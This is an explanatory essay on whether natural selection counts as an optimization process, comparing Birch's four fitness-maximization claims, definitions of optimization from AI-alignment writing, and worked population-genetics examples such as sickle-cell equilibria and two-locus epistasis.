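# Is natural selection an optimization process?

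## What is natural selection, and what might it maximize?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because the organisms that carry them differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and Darwin used it to explain how structures that look designed, such as the vertebrate eye, could arise without a designer. Biologists often describe the results in engineering terms, saying that selection "optimizes" a wing or that an animal "maximizes" its fitness. They have argued for decades over whether these terms are accurate, and much of the argument is about what exactly would be maximized.

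Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. One of Darwin's examples, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, concerns wolves. Some wolves have longer legs, so they run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They therefore leave more pups, which tend to have long legs too, and over many generations long legs spread. The pups must inherit the trait, but they need not inherit the success that came with it. Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that if tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height brings no advantage from then on.

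The arithmetic of selection is simpler in bacteria because they reproduce asexually. Suppose a flask holds two types of bacteria, A and B, and a weak dose of antibiotic. In each generation, three quarters of the A cells survive, but only half of the B cells do. Every survivor splits into two cells of its own type, so an A cell leaves 1.5 descendants on average and a B cell leaves 1.

| Generation | A cells | B cells | Share of A | Average descendants per cell |
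|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 1,440 | 10% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 240 | 1,440 | 14% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 360 | 1,440 | 20% | 1.10 |
| 3 | 540 | 1,440 | 27% | 1.14 |
| 4 | 810 | 1,440 | 36% | 1.18 |

The average rose only because A cells became a larger share of the flask. No individual cell improved, no B cells turned into A cells, and the number of B cells never fell.

### Fitness and the vocabulary of genes

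Fitness is the expected contribution of a type to the next generation. The figures 1.5 and 1 are absolute fitnesses, that is, expected numbers of surviving descendants per individual over one life cycle. Relative fitness compares a type with some reference type. If food ran short and both figures halved, to 0.75 and 0.5, the absolute fitnesses would have changed a great deal, while A would still be 1.5 times as fit as B. Mean fitness is the average over all members of the population, which is the last column of the table. For organisms that simply copy themselves, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give the standard rule for a type's share $p$, where $w$ is the type's fitness and $\bar{w}$ the mean:

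$$p_{\text{next}} = p \cdot \frac{w}{\bar{w}}$$

In generation 0 this gives 0.10 × 1.5 / 1.05, or about 14%, as in the table. A type spreads whenever its fitness is above the current average.

Relative fitness is convenient because populations cannot grow forever, and a model that tracks only each type's share of the population can ignore crowding. But in such models the modeller sets the population's size independently of fitness, so the population would not shrink even if all its members became feeble. Smith and colleagues add that relative fitness does not allow comparisons between populations. Dividing each type's fitness by the current average also makes the mean 1 in every generation, whatever has happened to the organisms, so anyone who claims that mean fitness has risen needs a fixed standard of comparison.

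Counting descendants can also mislead because it leaves out time. Godfrey-Smith describes two types whose members all survive to split in two, one type after a day and the other after two days. Every individual has exactly two offspring, but the first type multiplies by 2 each day and the second by only the square root of 2, about 1.41, so the first takes over. The difference appears in growth rate per day but not in offspring per lifetime. The claim that selection maximizes fitness is therefore incomplete until the speaker says which measure of fitness they mean.

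For organisms that reproduce sexually, biologists usually track genes as well as types of organism. A locus is a place on a chromosome, and the alternative versions of a gene that can occupy it are alleles. Humans and most other animals have two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and so carry two alleles at most loci. An individual with two matching alleles at a locus is a homozygote there, and one with two different alleles is a heterozygote. The genotype is an organism's combination of alleles, and the phenotype is its body, physiology and behaviour. An allele's frequency is its share of all the gene copies at that locus in the population. A population is at equilibrium when its allele frequencies stay the same from one generation to the next, and the equilibrium is stable if the frequencies return after a small disturbance.

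Another measure, inclusive fitness, matters for social animals because they can pass on their genes without breeding, by helping relatives breed. It adds an organism's effect on its own number of offspring to its effects on its relatives' numbers of offspring, each weighted by how closely the relative is related to it. W. D. Hamilton introduced the measure in 1964, with weights of one half for full siblings and one eighth for cousins. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own so that its full sister can raise three extra. Its inclusive fitness changes by −1 + ½ × 3, a gain of one half, so selection can favour the sacrifice. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, stress a part of Hamilton's definition that readers often miss, which is that the calculation must leave out any extra offspring a bird has because its neighbours helped it more than is usual in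 the population. Those offspring already count towards the helpers' inclusive fitness, so including them again would overstate the advantage of helping.

### Selection is not the whole of evolution

R. A. Fisher (1930) opened the preface to *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* with the sentence "Natural Selection is not Evolution." Fisher was one of the founders of population genetics, the mathematical study of how allele frequencies change. He complained that people had used "natural selection" as shorthand for Darwin's and Wallace's whole theory of how species change, and so had hardly ever studied selection as a principle in its own right. He compared this to discussing statistical mechanics only when explaining how heat travels through solids.

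Evolution, in the usual textbook sense, is any change in allele frequencies across generations. It can happen without natural selection, because mutation, migration and chance (called genetic drift) also change these frequencies. Selection can also happen without evolution. Suppose each of two types reproduces better when it is the rarer one. At some intermediate mixture their advantages cancel and the frequencies stop changing, although each type's traits still affect how many offspring it leaves. Darwin explained a lasting mixture of this general kind in plants that keep two forms of flower because, he thought, the difference promotes cross-fertilization.

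If migrants keep bringing poorly suited alleles into a population, its failure to improve is no evidence against selection, which may be constantly acting against those alleles. To test fairly whether selection maximizes anything, we have to consider what happens when selection alone changes allele frequencies.

Even then, the term "natural selection" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a narrow sense, which covers only differences in survival and reproduction, from a wide sense, which covers the full cycle, including inheritance. In a sexual species, each parent passes on only one of its two alleles at a locus, and fertilization puts them into new combinations. This reshuffling is part of selection only in the wide sense. If it makes the offspring of very fit parents less fit, whether selection caused the decline depends partly on which sense is meant.

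### Ecologists and population geneticists

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), describes a rift between two branches of biology. One is evolutionary ecology, whose textbooks openly assume that selection maximizes fitness. In a 1992 book on life histories (the timing of growth, breeding and death), Roff wrote that most of the analyses it covers assume that "natural selection maximizes some measure of fitness", subject to trade-offs. In a 2012 textbook on behavioural ecology (the study of how an animal's behaviour serves its survival and reproduction), Davies, Krebs and West wrote that selection should design individuals to maximize their fitness, and that models of optimal behaviour can start from that assumption.

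Most population geneticists are on the other side. Birch takes A. W. F. Edwards as their spokesman. In 2007, Edwards called the description of evolution as a process that tends to increase fitness "misleading in general". He thought hill-climbing metaphors were "too crude" for the way genes pass from parents to offspring.

*Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (Van Cleve, 2023) traces the history of this disagreement. A theorem that Fisher published in 1930 seemed to show that selection always raises a population's average fitness, and Hamilton appealed to the same idea when he proposed that selection maximizes inclusive fitness. Population geneticists then produced models in which average fitness falls. By the 1970s the dispute had widened to how much of evolution selection explains. John Maynard Smith, who brought game theory into the study of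 animal behaviour, held to fitness maximization and thought it reasonable to set genetic complications aside. The biologist Alan Grafen later called this approach the "phenotypic gambit", a bet that one can understand how a trait evolved while ignoring the genes behind it. Nobody knows those genes in any detail for most traits in most species, so behavioural ecologists could model little without making this assumption.

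If population geneticists are right that selection does not maximize anything, ecologists have built whole research programmes on an assumption that is unjustified or even provably false. But as Birch observes, that view also makes it harder to explain why changes in gene frequency so regularly produce organisms that fit their surroundings so well.

The ecologists' side accepts the mathematics. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) grant that other quantities, such as plain offspring number, predict changes in gene frequency accurately in a wider range of models, but they argue that biologists could hardly do without inclusive fitness when studying social behaviour. Wild and West also treat the claim that organisms appear as if designed to maximize fitness as an approximation. The dispute is therefore partly about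 how exact the claim has to be, and it also arises partly because the two camps tend to use "maximize" to mean different things.

### Four claims

Birch's companion article, *Fitness maximization*, sorts the possible meanings with two distinctions. The first is between claims about equilibrium, where a population comes to rest, and claims about change, the direction in which it moves before then. The second is between the average fitness of a population and the fitness of the individuals in it. Together they give four claims, and Birch's labels for them recur below.

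| | Equilibrium | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **Population average** | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum, so that any shift in allele frequencies would lower it | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably shifts allele frequencies in a way that raises mean fitness |
| **Individual** | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when every organism has the feasible phenotype that gives it the highest individual (or inclusive) fitness | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population toward the state that MAX-C describes |

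The top row is the one population geneticists usually have in mind. It corresponds to Sewall Wright's adaptive landscape, in which a population climbs a surface whose height is its mean fitness and whose other dimensions are allele frequencies. The maximum in MAX-A can be local, meaning a hilltop with a higher hill elsewhere. MAX-B does not require the population ever to reach a hilltop, so some theorists would not call it a maximization principle.

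The bottom row shows the ecologists' notion of maximizing, which is closer to the one in economics, where a person makes the best choice that a budget allows. Ecologists predict the feasible phenotype that would be best for an organism that "wanted" to maximize its fitness, though they don't suppose that the organism reasons about anything. The restriction to feasible phenotypes matters a lot, since a wolf that ran faster without needing more food or risking more injury would be fitter, but that phenotype isn't available.

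All four claims hold in the flask of bacteria, provided the two types' fitnesses stay fixed. The share of A cells approaches 100%, average fitness rises at every step toward 1.5, and at the end every cell is of the fitter type. Someone who thinks mainly of cases like this could easily treat the four claims as one.

However, they are logically separate, so a process could satisfy one and fail the others. In the top row, every stable resting place might be a hilltop even if selection were poor at bringing populations there from the slopes. Or selection might only ever move populations uphill, yet leave them at rest halfway. Similarly, in the bottom row, knowing where a population would settle does not tell us whether it is heading there.

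Birch's example of sickle-cell anaemia shows the difference between the rows. People with two copies of the sickle allele have the disease, people with one copy resist malaria, and people with none are not resistant. Suppose that in a malarial region these three genotypes have the invented fitnesses 0.1, 1 and 0.9, and that people mate at random. If the sickle allele starts at a frequency of one half, then half of all newborns are resistant carriers, a quarter have the disease, and mean fitness is 0.75. Selection then reduces the allele's frequency until it settles at one tenth. Mean fitness rises to 0.91, the highest value that any allele frequency allows under random mating, which is consistent with MAX-A and MAX-B. But the share of newborns with the best phenotype falls from 50% to 18%, so the equilibrium conflicts with MAX-C and the direction of change conflicts with MAX-D.

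The two rows can therefore contradict each other if both are read as claims about the same stretch of time. Birch reconciles them by giving them different timescales. The top row covers the short run, in which selection works on the alleles already present, and the bottom row covers a run long enough for new mutations to change the options. For example, a new allele that gave resistance to malaria in a single copy and did no harm in two could invade the sickle-cell population and upset its equilibrium. Ecologists who rely on MAX-C usually have the longer run in mind.

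## What counts as an optimization process?

Birch's four claims differ over what selection would maximize and when, but they leave open what makes a process count as optimizing. Writers on AI have proposed several competing answers, partly because they want to tell whether a program is pursuing a goal of its own. Four simple cases show how these answers differ: a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, the cap on a bottle of water, a thermostat, and a chess program. It seems clear that the chess program optimizes and the bottle cap doesn't, but the ball and the thermostat are harder to classify.

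### A score and a set of candidates

In mathematics, an optimization problem consists of an objective function, which gives every candidate a score, and a feasible set, which contains the permitted candidates. A solution is a feasible candidate with the highest score, or the lowest if the aim is to minimize. An optimization algorithm is a procedure that outputs a solution or something close to one.

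Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, works through a program that finds the square root of two by minimizing

$$f(x) = (x^2 - 2)^2$$

which is zero when $x^2 = 2$. Starting from a guess of 1, the program computes the slope there, which is −4, and moves downhill by a thousandth of that amount, to 1.004. The score falls from 1 to about 0.984. The program repeats this until the slope is almost zero. This is gradient descent, the method that engineers also use to train AI models. It never surveys the other candidates, so its result depends on where it starts. From −1 it would settle on the negative root, which is equally good. From exactly 0, where the slope happens to be zero, it would stop at once at a point worse than all its neighbours.

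The definition specifies what an optimization problem is, but not which physical processes are solving one. We can choose height as the objective function and the surface of the bowl as the feasible set, and the ball will come to rest at the minimum. But first it overshoots the bottom and climbs the far side, so its height doesn't always fall. In Birch's terms, a claim about equilibrium holds for the ball, but the matching claim about change does not. If the objective function is instead total energy, which depends on speed as well as height, friction lowers it until the ball stops, and both claims hold.

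### Hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from results. Nearly all the ways of rearranging the atoms of a Toyota Corolla would give something that doesn't drive, so a working car is very unlikely to come about by random assembly. The Corolla is not optimal, because faster and safer cars are possible, but it is optimized. In a second essay, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky turns this into a number. Rank all possible outcomes by the preferences attributed to the process, and then compute

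$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}}$$

Optimization is measured in bits, and hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20. Suppose a bacterium has 1,024 possible genotypes and the population ends up consisting of the fittest. That is 10 bits of optimization, and ending with the fourth fittest would be 8. But if someone also counts sequences that produce no living cell, bringing the total to 1,048,576, the first result counts as 20 bits although the process is the same. The number of bits therefore depends on a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the baseline explicit with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent doesn't act. For natural selection, a reasonable default would be the same population with mutation and chance but no differences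 in fitness.

A small target can also be easy to hit. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a program that must print ten million identical binary digits. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, yet a few lines of code can do it. Yudkowsky replied that the task would be hard for someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed. Difficulty depends on how the target can be reached, in biology as well. *Counting arguments and AI* gives the example of green opsin, a light-sensitive protein that is very improbable as a random sequence but fairly easy to reach from red opsin.

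Yudkowsky also thinks it is worth attributing preferences to something only if doing so improves prediction. Someone playing Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could predict that it would win without being able to predict its moves. But if a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads doesn't help predict anything further. By this standard the ball and the thermostat are borderline at best, because short mechanical descriptions predict their behavior well.

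A drawback is that the answer depends on what the observer knows, as Yudkowsky accepts. Daniel Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, objects that such a test fails for anyone who can compute a program's behaviour directly from its source code. A chess program shouldn't stop being an optimizer when someone reads its code.

Filan mainly argues against a simpler idea, that a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. A bottle cap passes this test, since without it the water would evaporate or spill. Filan admits that the cap doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than any goal does. So he adds the example of his liver. It is complicated, and he would earn no money without it, but it would be absurd to conclude that it optimizes his bank balance.

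The test also wrongly excludes some real optimizers, as Filan points out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. A thermostat with an identical backup would be one. Removing the first thermostat leaves the room just as warm, but until then it was the one regulating the temperature.

### Returning after a disturbance

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. If a user overwrites the square-root program's current guess with 1.7 halfway through, later steps bring it back to about 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

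The ball counts as an optimization process because it still ends at the bottom after a push. Billiard balls don't count, since moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't count either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a nudge puts it in. The bottle cap doesn't count because its target set is no smaller than its basin of attraction. Water inside the bottle stays there, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

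Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. The ball recovers from a push but not from a barrier across the slope, whereas a robot assigned to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. He also asks how easily a small change to the system would give it a new target. Turning the dial is enough for the thermostat, but redirecting the ball requires reshaping the bowl. He doesn't require a separate part that does the optimizing. A growing tree recovers from losing a branch, though it can't be divided into an optimizer and a thing being optimized.

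Flint's definition is broad and, as he acknowledges, very close to the standard notion of a dynamical system with an attractor, a set of states toward which the system settles. *Defining optimization* observes that most proposed definitions admit such systems, including extremely simple ones, although people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Flint also gives no threshold for how small the target set must be. But his definition fits awkwardly with a program that finds the minimum of a function by solving an equation in one step, because the program doesn't approach the target gradually.

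### Looking inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Under this definition, producing good results is not enough. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, although a human designer optimized it.

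This definition gives the intuitive answer for the cap and the chess program, and it explains why reading the code makes no difference. But it excludes a lot. A thermostat stores its target temperature but doesn't search. Neither would a guided missile that tracked its target with a model of the world and steered by fixed formulas. Hubinger and colleagues adopt the definition because they worry about systems that push the world in a coherent but unsafe direction, and they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

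Abram Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process can produce any of the candidates, get feedback on each and try again, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile or a thermostat, steers a single course of events, and each decision changes what it can do next. To say that the missile hit a small target, we have to compare its path with paths it never took. A chess program is a controller during the game, where it can't take moves back, but it uses selection to choose each move from the many it has examined.

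| Definition | Ball in a bowl | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm that improves a score | Depends on the score chosen | No | Doubtful, as it compares no candidates | Yes |
| Small target, and a goal that aids prediction (Yudkowsky) | Borderline | No | Borderline | Yes, for an observer who can't compute its moves |
| Return to a small target set (Flint) | Yes, weakly | No | Yes | Yes, against opponents it can beat |
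| Internal search with a stored objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Selection or control (Demski) | Neither | Neither | Control | Control, using selection |

### Can anything be described as an optimizer?

The economist Robin Hanson commented under *Optimization* that we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences unless we limit which preferences we consider. For example, Hubinger and colleagues describe a scoring rule that gives 1 for whatever the system actually does and 0 for anything else. A bottle cap maximizes this score, and so would a population evolving entirely by chance.

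Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson was that a claim about preferences must make predictions in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. For a dynamical system, a good way to ensure this is to require that the score depend only on the system's present state and stay the same throughout. The claim that the system always raises its score can then be false. Suppose a population goes from mostly allele A to mostly B, then to mostly C, and back to mostly A. A score $f$ that rose at every stage would need

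$$f(A) < f(B) < f(C) < f(A)$$

which is impossible. If the score may change along the way, the difficulty disappears, but so does most of the content of the claim.

The score also has to be measurable without looking at the result. If "fitter" just means "became more common", selection favours the fitter type whatever happens. In the flask of bacteria, a biologist could measure each type's survival in a separate culture and predict from the results that A will take over the mixture, and that prediction could be wrong. Even a successful prediction doesn't show which quantity selection tends to increase, because the share of A cells, the total number of cells and the average number of descendants all rise in the flask. Only a case in which some of these rise and others don't could distinguish them.

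An informative description of this kind doesn't have to involve a goal. Physicists can derive the paths of planets from the rule that a quantity called the action is stationary, which often means that it is as small as possible. Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether Yudkowsky would have to call this principle infinitely intelligent. The principle gives precise predictions, so it isn't trivial, but physicists can predict the same paths from the laws of motion without referring to anything the planets minimize. By Yudkowsky's rule about the coin, there is therefore no reason to attribute a preference.

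### What natural selection would have to supply

The mathematical definition would require a score for genotypes or populations that stays fixed during selection. The flask has such a score as long as the two survival rates stay the same. To resemble an algorithm that improves step by step, selection must also raise the score reliably, as in MAX-B. An increase in most generations or on average would be a weaker result. Yudkowsky's measure doesn't need a numerical score, but it needs a consistent ranking. He says that when allele A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, we can't interpret the cycling as optimization.

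Flint's definition would require a stable target. If someone kills half the A cells in the flask, the population still moves toward 100% A, so it meets the condition. Killing every A cell would push the population out of the basin unless mutation produced the type again. The definition doesn't require the target to be good by any standard. A population that reliably returned to a state of low average fitness would also qualify, so evidence of a stable equilibrium can't by itself support MAX-A or MAX-C.

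The requirement of a stored objective is harder for natural selection to meet. Nothing in the flask records the survival rates; the cells just live or die. To say that this process meets the definition, one would have to argue that the births and deaths themselves represent the objective. Hubinger and colleagues write that evolution selects organisms for inclusive fitness "to a first approximation", but they use this as an illustration in an argument about AI training, and they say they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

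Demski calls natural selection "obviously a selection process", since it tries out many genotypes and keeps some of them. But his typical selection process can return to any candidate, and a candidate's quality doesn't depend on what came before. In evolution, a population can lose an allele permanently, and a genotype's success may depend on which others are already common. The trials are also living organisms, so their successes and failures count when they happen, as they do in a control process. Demski grants that evolution looks more like an algorithm working on live events than one that only has to deliver a good final answer, and he takes this as a sign that he hasn't yet drawn the distinction between selection and control correctly.

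## Does selection raise the average fitness of a population?

The mean fitness of the population is the oldest candidate for a score that selection reliably raises, and Birch's MAX-A and MAX-B are both claims about it. Both can be proved when fitness depends on one locus and a few other conditions hold, but they can fail when fitness depends on two loci.

### Wright's two landscapes

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the adaptive landscape at a genetics congress in 1932. Pigliucci (2008) recounts in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* that the organizer, E. M. East, feared that biologists wouldn't follow Wright's mathematics without pictures. Wright therefore drew a contour map on which height stood for fitness, and wrote that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak". This peak is called a local optimum because there may be higher ones elsewhere. Wright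 expected a great many peaks, and thought that chance changes in small populations could carry a species across the valleys between them. Fisher, however, argued that there would be fewer stable peaks as more genes were involved, and that a single peak with ridges was more likely, according to Dietrich and Skipper (2015) in *A Shifting Terrain*.

Wright drew two versions of the map. In one, each point is a genotype, and its height is the fitness of an organism with that genotype, so a population is a scatter of points. Wright drew the genotypes as a network. With two alleles at each of five loci, there are 32 homozygous genotypes, each one gene replacement away from five others. Pigliucci objects that nobody can lay such a network flat with all neighbours side by side, so the map's smooth hills don't correspond to anything.

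MAX-A and MAX-B concern the other version, the landscape over allele frequencies, where each point describes a whole population. Wright's biographer William Provine called the two versions "mathematically wholly incompatible" (quoted in Discover's *Notes on Sewall Wright*).

### Why the climb works at one locus

Suppose a locus has two alleles, A and a, with frequencies $p$ and $1-p$. If organisms mate at random, each newborn in effect draws two alleles from a common pool, so the genotypes AA, Aa and aa have frequencies $p^2$, $2p(1-p)$ and $(1-p)^2$. If their fitnesses are constants, mean fitness is

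$$\bar{w} = p^2 w_{AA} + 2p(1-p)\,w_{Aa} + (1-p)^2 w_{aa}$$

Wright (1942) showed in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution* how selection moves a population along this curve. A copy of A has another A as its partner with probability $p$ and an a with probability $1-p$. The average fitness of the A copies is therefore $w_A = p\,w_{AA} + (1-p)\,w_{Aa}$, and by the same reasoning $w_a = p\,w_{Aa} + (1-p)\,w_{aa}$. The rule for bacterial types also works for copies of an allele: the new frequency is the old one times $w_A/\bar{w}$. Subtracting the old frequency, and using the fact that $\bar{w} = p\,w_A + (1-p)\,w_a$, gives

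$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(w_A - w_a)}{\bar{w}}$$

Differentiating $\bar{w}$ shows that its slope is $2(w_A - w_a)$. The 2 appears because every individual carries two copies. Substituting the slope gives Wright's formula:

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)}{2\bar{w}} \cdot \frac{d\bar{w}}{dp}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ reflects how much variation the population has, and it is zero once one allele has disappeared. The slope sets the direction of change, so A becomes more common exactly when a higher frequency of A would raise mean fitness. However, the slope appears in the derivation only because it equals twice the difference in fitness between the two alleles. Fisher objected to the formula for this reason, complaining that it presents selection, which acts on individuals, "as though it were governed by the average condition of the species" (recounted in Frank 2011, *Wright's adaptive landscape versus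 Fisher's fundamental theorem*).

Moving in the uphill direction doesn't quite guarantee a rise, because a long step could cross the peak and land lower on the far side. But $\bar{w}$ is a quadratic function of $p$, so we can write its change over one generation exactly:

$$\Delta\bar{w} = (\Delta p)^2\left[\frac{2\bar{w}}{p(1-p)} + w_{AA} - 2w_{Aa} + w_{aa}\right]$$

The only negative term in the bracket is $-2w_{Aa}$. The first term is always larger in size, at least $4w_{Aa}$, because heterozygotes alone contribute $2p(1-p)\,w_{Aa}$ to mean fitness. Mean fitness therefore never falls, and MAX-B holds. A population that starts exactly at the bottom of a valley stays there, but any disturbance sends it uphill, so the stable equilibria are the peaks, as MAX-A requires. Birch cites proofs of both results from 1959 and notes that they also assume selection acts only through differences in survival.

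### Sickle-cell anaemia

The sickle-cell case, which appeared earlier with invented fitnesses, is the standard example of heterozygote advantage, in which heterozygotes are the fittest. *1LocusSim a mobile-friendly simulator for teaching population genetics* gives fitnesses for regions of Africa where malaria is common and there is no modern medical care: 0.85 for people without the sickle allele, 1 for people with one copy and 0 for people with two. With these figures, Wright's formula gives the following.

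| Frequency of sickle allele | Mean fitness | Slope | Change in next generation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.853 | +0.277 | +0.16 |
| 5% | 0.862 | +0.185 | +0.51 |
| 10% | 0.869 | +0.070 | +0.36 |
| 13% | 0.870 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 20% | 0.864 | −0.160 | −1.48 |
| 30% | 0.837 | −0.390 | −4.90 |

The allele's frequency grows faster at 5% than at 1%, even though the slope is gentler, because selection has more variation to act on. While the allele is rare, nearly every copy is in a healthy carrier, but as it becomes common, more copies end up in people who have two. If $q$ is its frequency, sickle copies have an average fitness of $1-q$ and the other copies $0.85 + 0.15q$. These are equal when $q = 0.15/1.15$, or about 13%, where mean fitness is about 0.87.

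As with the invented fitnesses, MAX-A holds, because no other allele frequency gives a higher average fitness. MAX-C fails, because only 23% of newborns have the best genotype, while about 76% have no protection against malaria and almost 2% have sickle-cell disease. Carriers are at the peak of the landscape over genotypes, with a fitness of 1, but no population can stay there. If everyone were a carrier, a quarter of their children would inherit two sickle alleles and another quarter none, and mean fitness in that generation would be about 0.71.

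Allele frequencies in real populations don't always match this calculation. Habibzadeh (2024), in *The effect on the equilibrium sickle cell allele frequency*, reports a simulated equilibrium of around 14% when protection against malaria is the only advantage, but the observed frequency reaches 24% in parts of Africa. This gap doesn't necessarily contradict Wright's formula, because carriers may also have some protection against other diseases, which would move the fitness peak.

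Defenders of MAX-C can still read it as a claim about the long run. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes stops, which depend on genetic details, before reaching a final stop where MAX-C holds. As Birch replies, the population will reach that final stop only if suitable mutations arise and the environment stays the same for long enough.

### Stuck on a lower peak

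A third allele at the sickle-cell locus, haemoglobin C, could be such a next stop. It also protects against malaria, and having two copies causes a much milder disorder than sickle-cell anaemia. Whether it spreads depends on the fitnesses of the six genotypes. The first row below gives A. C. Allison's estimates for West Africa, which Gardner (2003) uses in *Adaptive Topographies*. The second row comes from a sample in Burkina Faso that *Resistance to malaria in humans* discusses. A is the ordinary allele and S the sickle allele. Only the ratios within a row matter.

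| Estimates | AA | AS | SS | AC | SC | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa (Allison) | 0.991 | 1.104 | 0.218 | 0.982 | 0.788 | 1.446 |
| Burkina Faso | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1 |

On Allison's figures, a population with only A and S settles with S at about 11% and a mean fitness of about 1.00. A new C allele is almost always paired with an A or an S, which gives it an average fitness of only 0.96, so it dies out. C would have to make up roughly 8% of the alleles before it could spread from this equilibrium, even though a population with only C would have a mean fitness of 1.446. The sickle-cell equilibrium is therefore a local optimum, and selection keeps the population there because any small increase in C lowers mean fitness.

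The Burkina Faso figures give the opposite result. Mean fitness with only A and S present is about 0.875. A rare C allele has an average fitness of 0.887, so it spreads, and it eventually replaces both of the others. The conclusion about whether real populations are stuck therefore depends on small differences between estimates, and it may also depend on the assumption that fitnesses are constant. Gonçalves, Gupta and Penman (2016) point out in *Sickle haemoglobin, haemoglobin C and malaria mortality feedbacks* that people with S or C seem to transmit malaria parasites more readily. If so, the spread of these alleles could change how much malaria there is, and therefore how much of an advantage resistance gives.

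### Two loci

In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that with two loci a population may not reach even a local optimum of mean fitness. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists his three results: mean fitness isn't a function of allele frequencies alone, a population generally doesn't come to rest where mean fitness is stationary, and mean fitness may fall from one generation to the next.

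The trouble arises because epistasis makes some combinations of alleles fitter than the separate alleles would suggest, and recombination, the reshuffling of alleles when a parent makes eggs or sperm, breaks those combinations up. The invented fitnesses below produce all three of Moran's results.

| | BB | Bb | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AA** | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **Aa** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **aa** | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

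Allele A goes well with B, and a with b. Suppose the loci are on different chromosomes, and that half of all eggs and sperm initially carry AB and the other half carry ab. Random mating then produces one quarter AABB, one half AaBb and one quarter aabb, with a mean fitness of 0.9. But half of the eggs and sperm that AaBb parents make carry the mismatched pairs Ab or aB. These pairs make up 28% of all the eggs and sperm that form the next generation, and some of them meet to produce the very unfit AAbb and aaBB. Mean fitness falls to 0.885, then to 0.869 and 0.863, and settles at 0.859. Both allele frequencies stay at one half throughout, so the population stays at the same point on a map of allele frequencies.

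The population returns to this equilibrium after a small disturbance, but the equilibrium isn't a peak of mean fitness, which would be higher with a slightly larger share of AB and ab. In every generation, selection increases that share and recombination reduces it, and at equilibrium the two effects cancel.

If we use "selection" in the narrow sense, we can attribute the fall to recombination and say that selection was still pushing mean fitness upward, but then we can no longer use MAX-B to predict whether mean fitness will rise or fall in a sexual population. The result also doesn't depend on allele frequencies staying constant. If the population starts with 60% AB and 40% ab, selection moves the allele frequencies at both loci towards one half, and mean fitness still drops in the first generation, from 0.896 to 0.882. No mutation, migration or drift is involved. Birch explains that an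 allele spreads if its present carriers do better than average, whatever combinations it will be part of in their offspring.

Birch reports that Warren Ewens in 1968 and Samuel Karlin in 1975 strengthened Moran's conclusions with similar results. Gardner describes a two-locus model by Alan Hastings that has four stable equilibria, none of them at a maximum or minimum of mean fitness. *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models* (Hastings 1987) models a trait for which an intermediate value is best. The population's average trait value moves steadily towards the best value, but mean fitness sometimes falls. It can fall because it also depends on how widely individuals are spread around the average, and recombination can widen that spread.

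### How good is the approximation?

Even where selection does climb, it doesn't usually take the steepest route. The philosopher Samir Okasha makes this point in *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of a 2018 book, and concludes that it is misleading to liken selection to goal-directed choice. The detour appears even in the simplest model. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) illustrate it in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* with three asexual types whose fitnesses are 3, 2 and 1. Suppose that the best type makes up 1% of the population and the other two 49.5% each. The steepest way up would replace the worst type with the best and leave the middle one alone. Instead, the middle type's share initially grows about 16 times as fast as the best type's, because there is so much more of it to multiply. (The path does count as the steepest under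 a special measure of distance between populations.)

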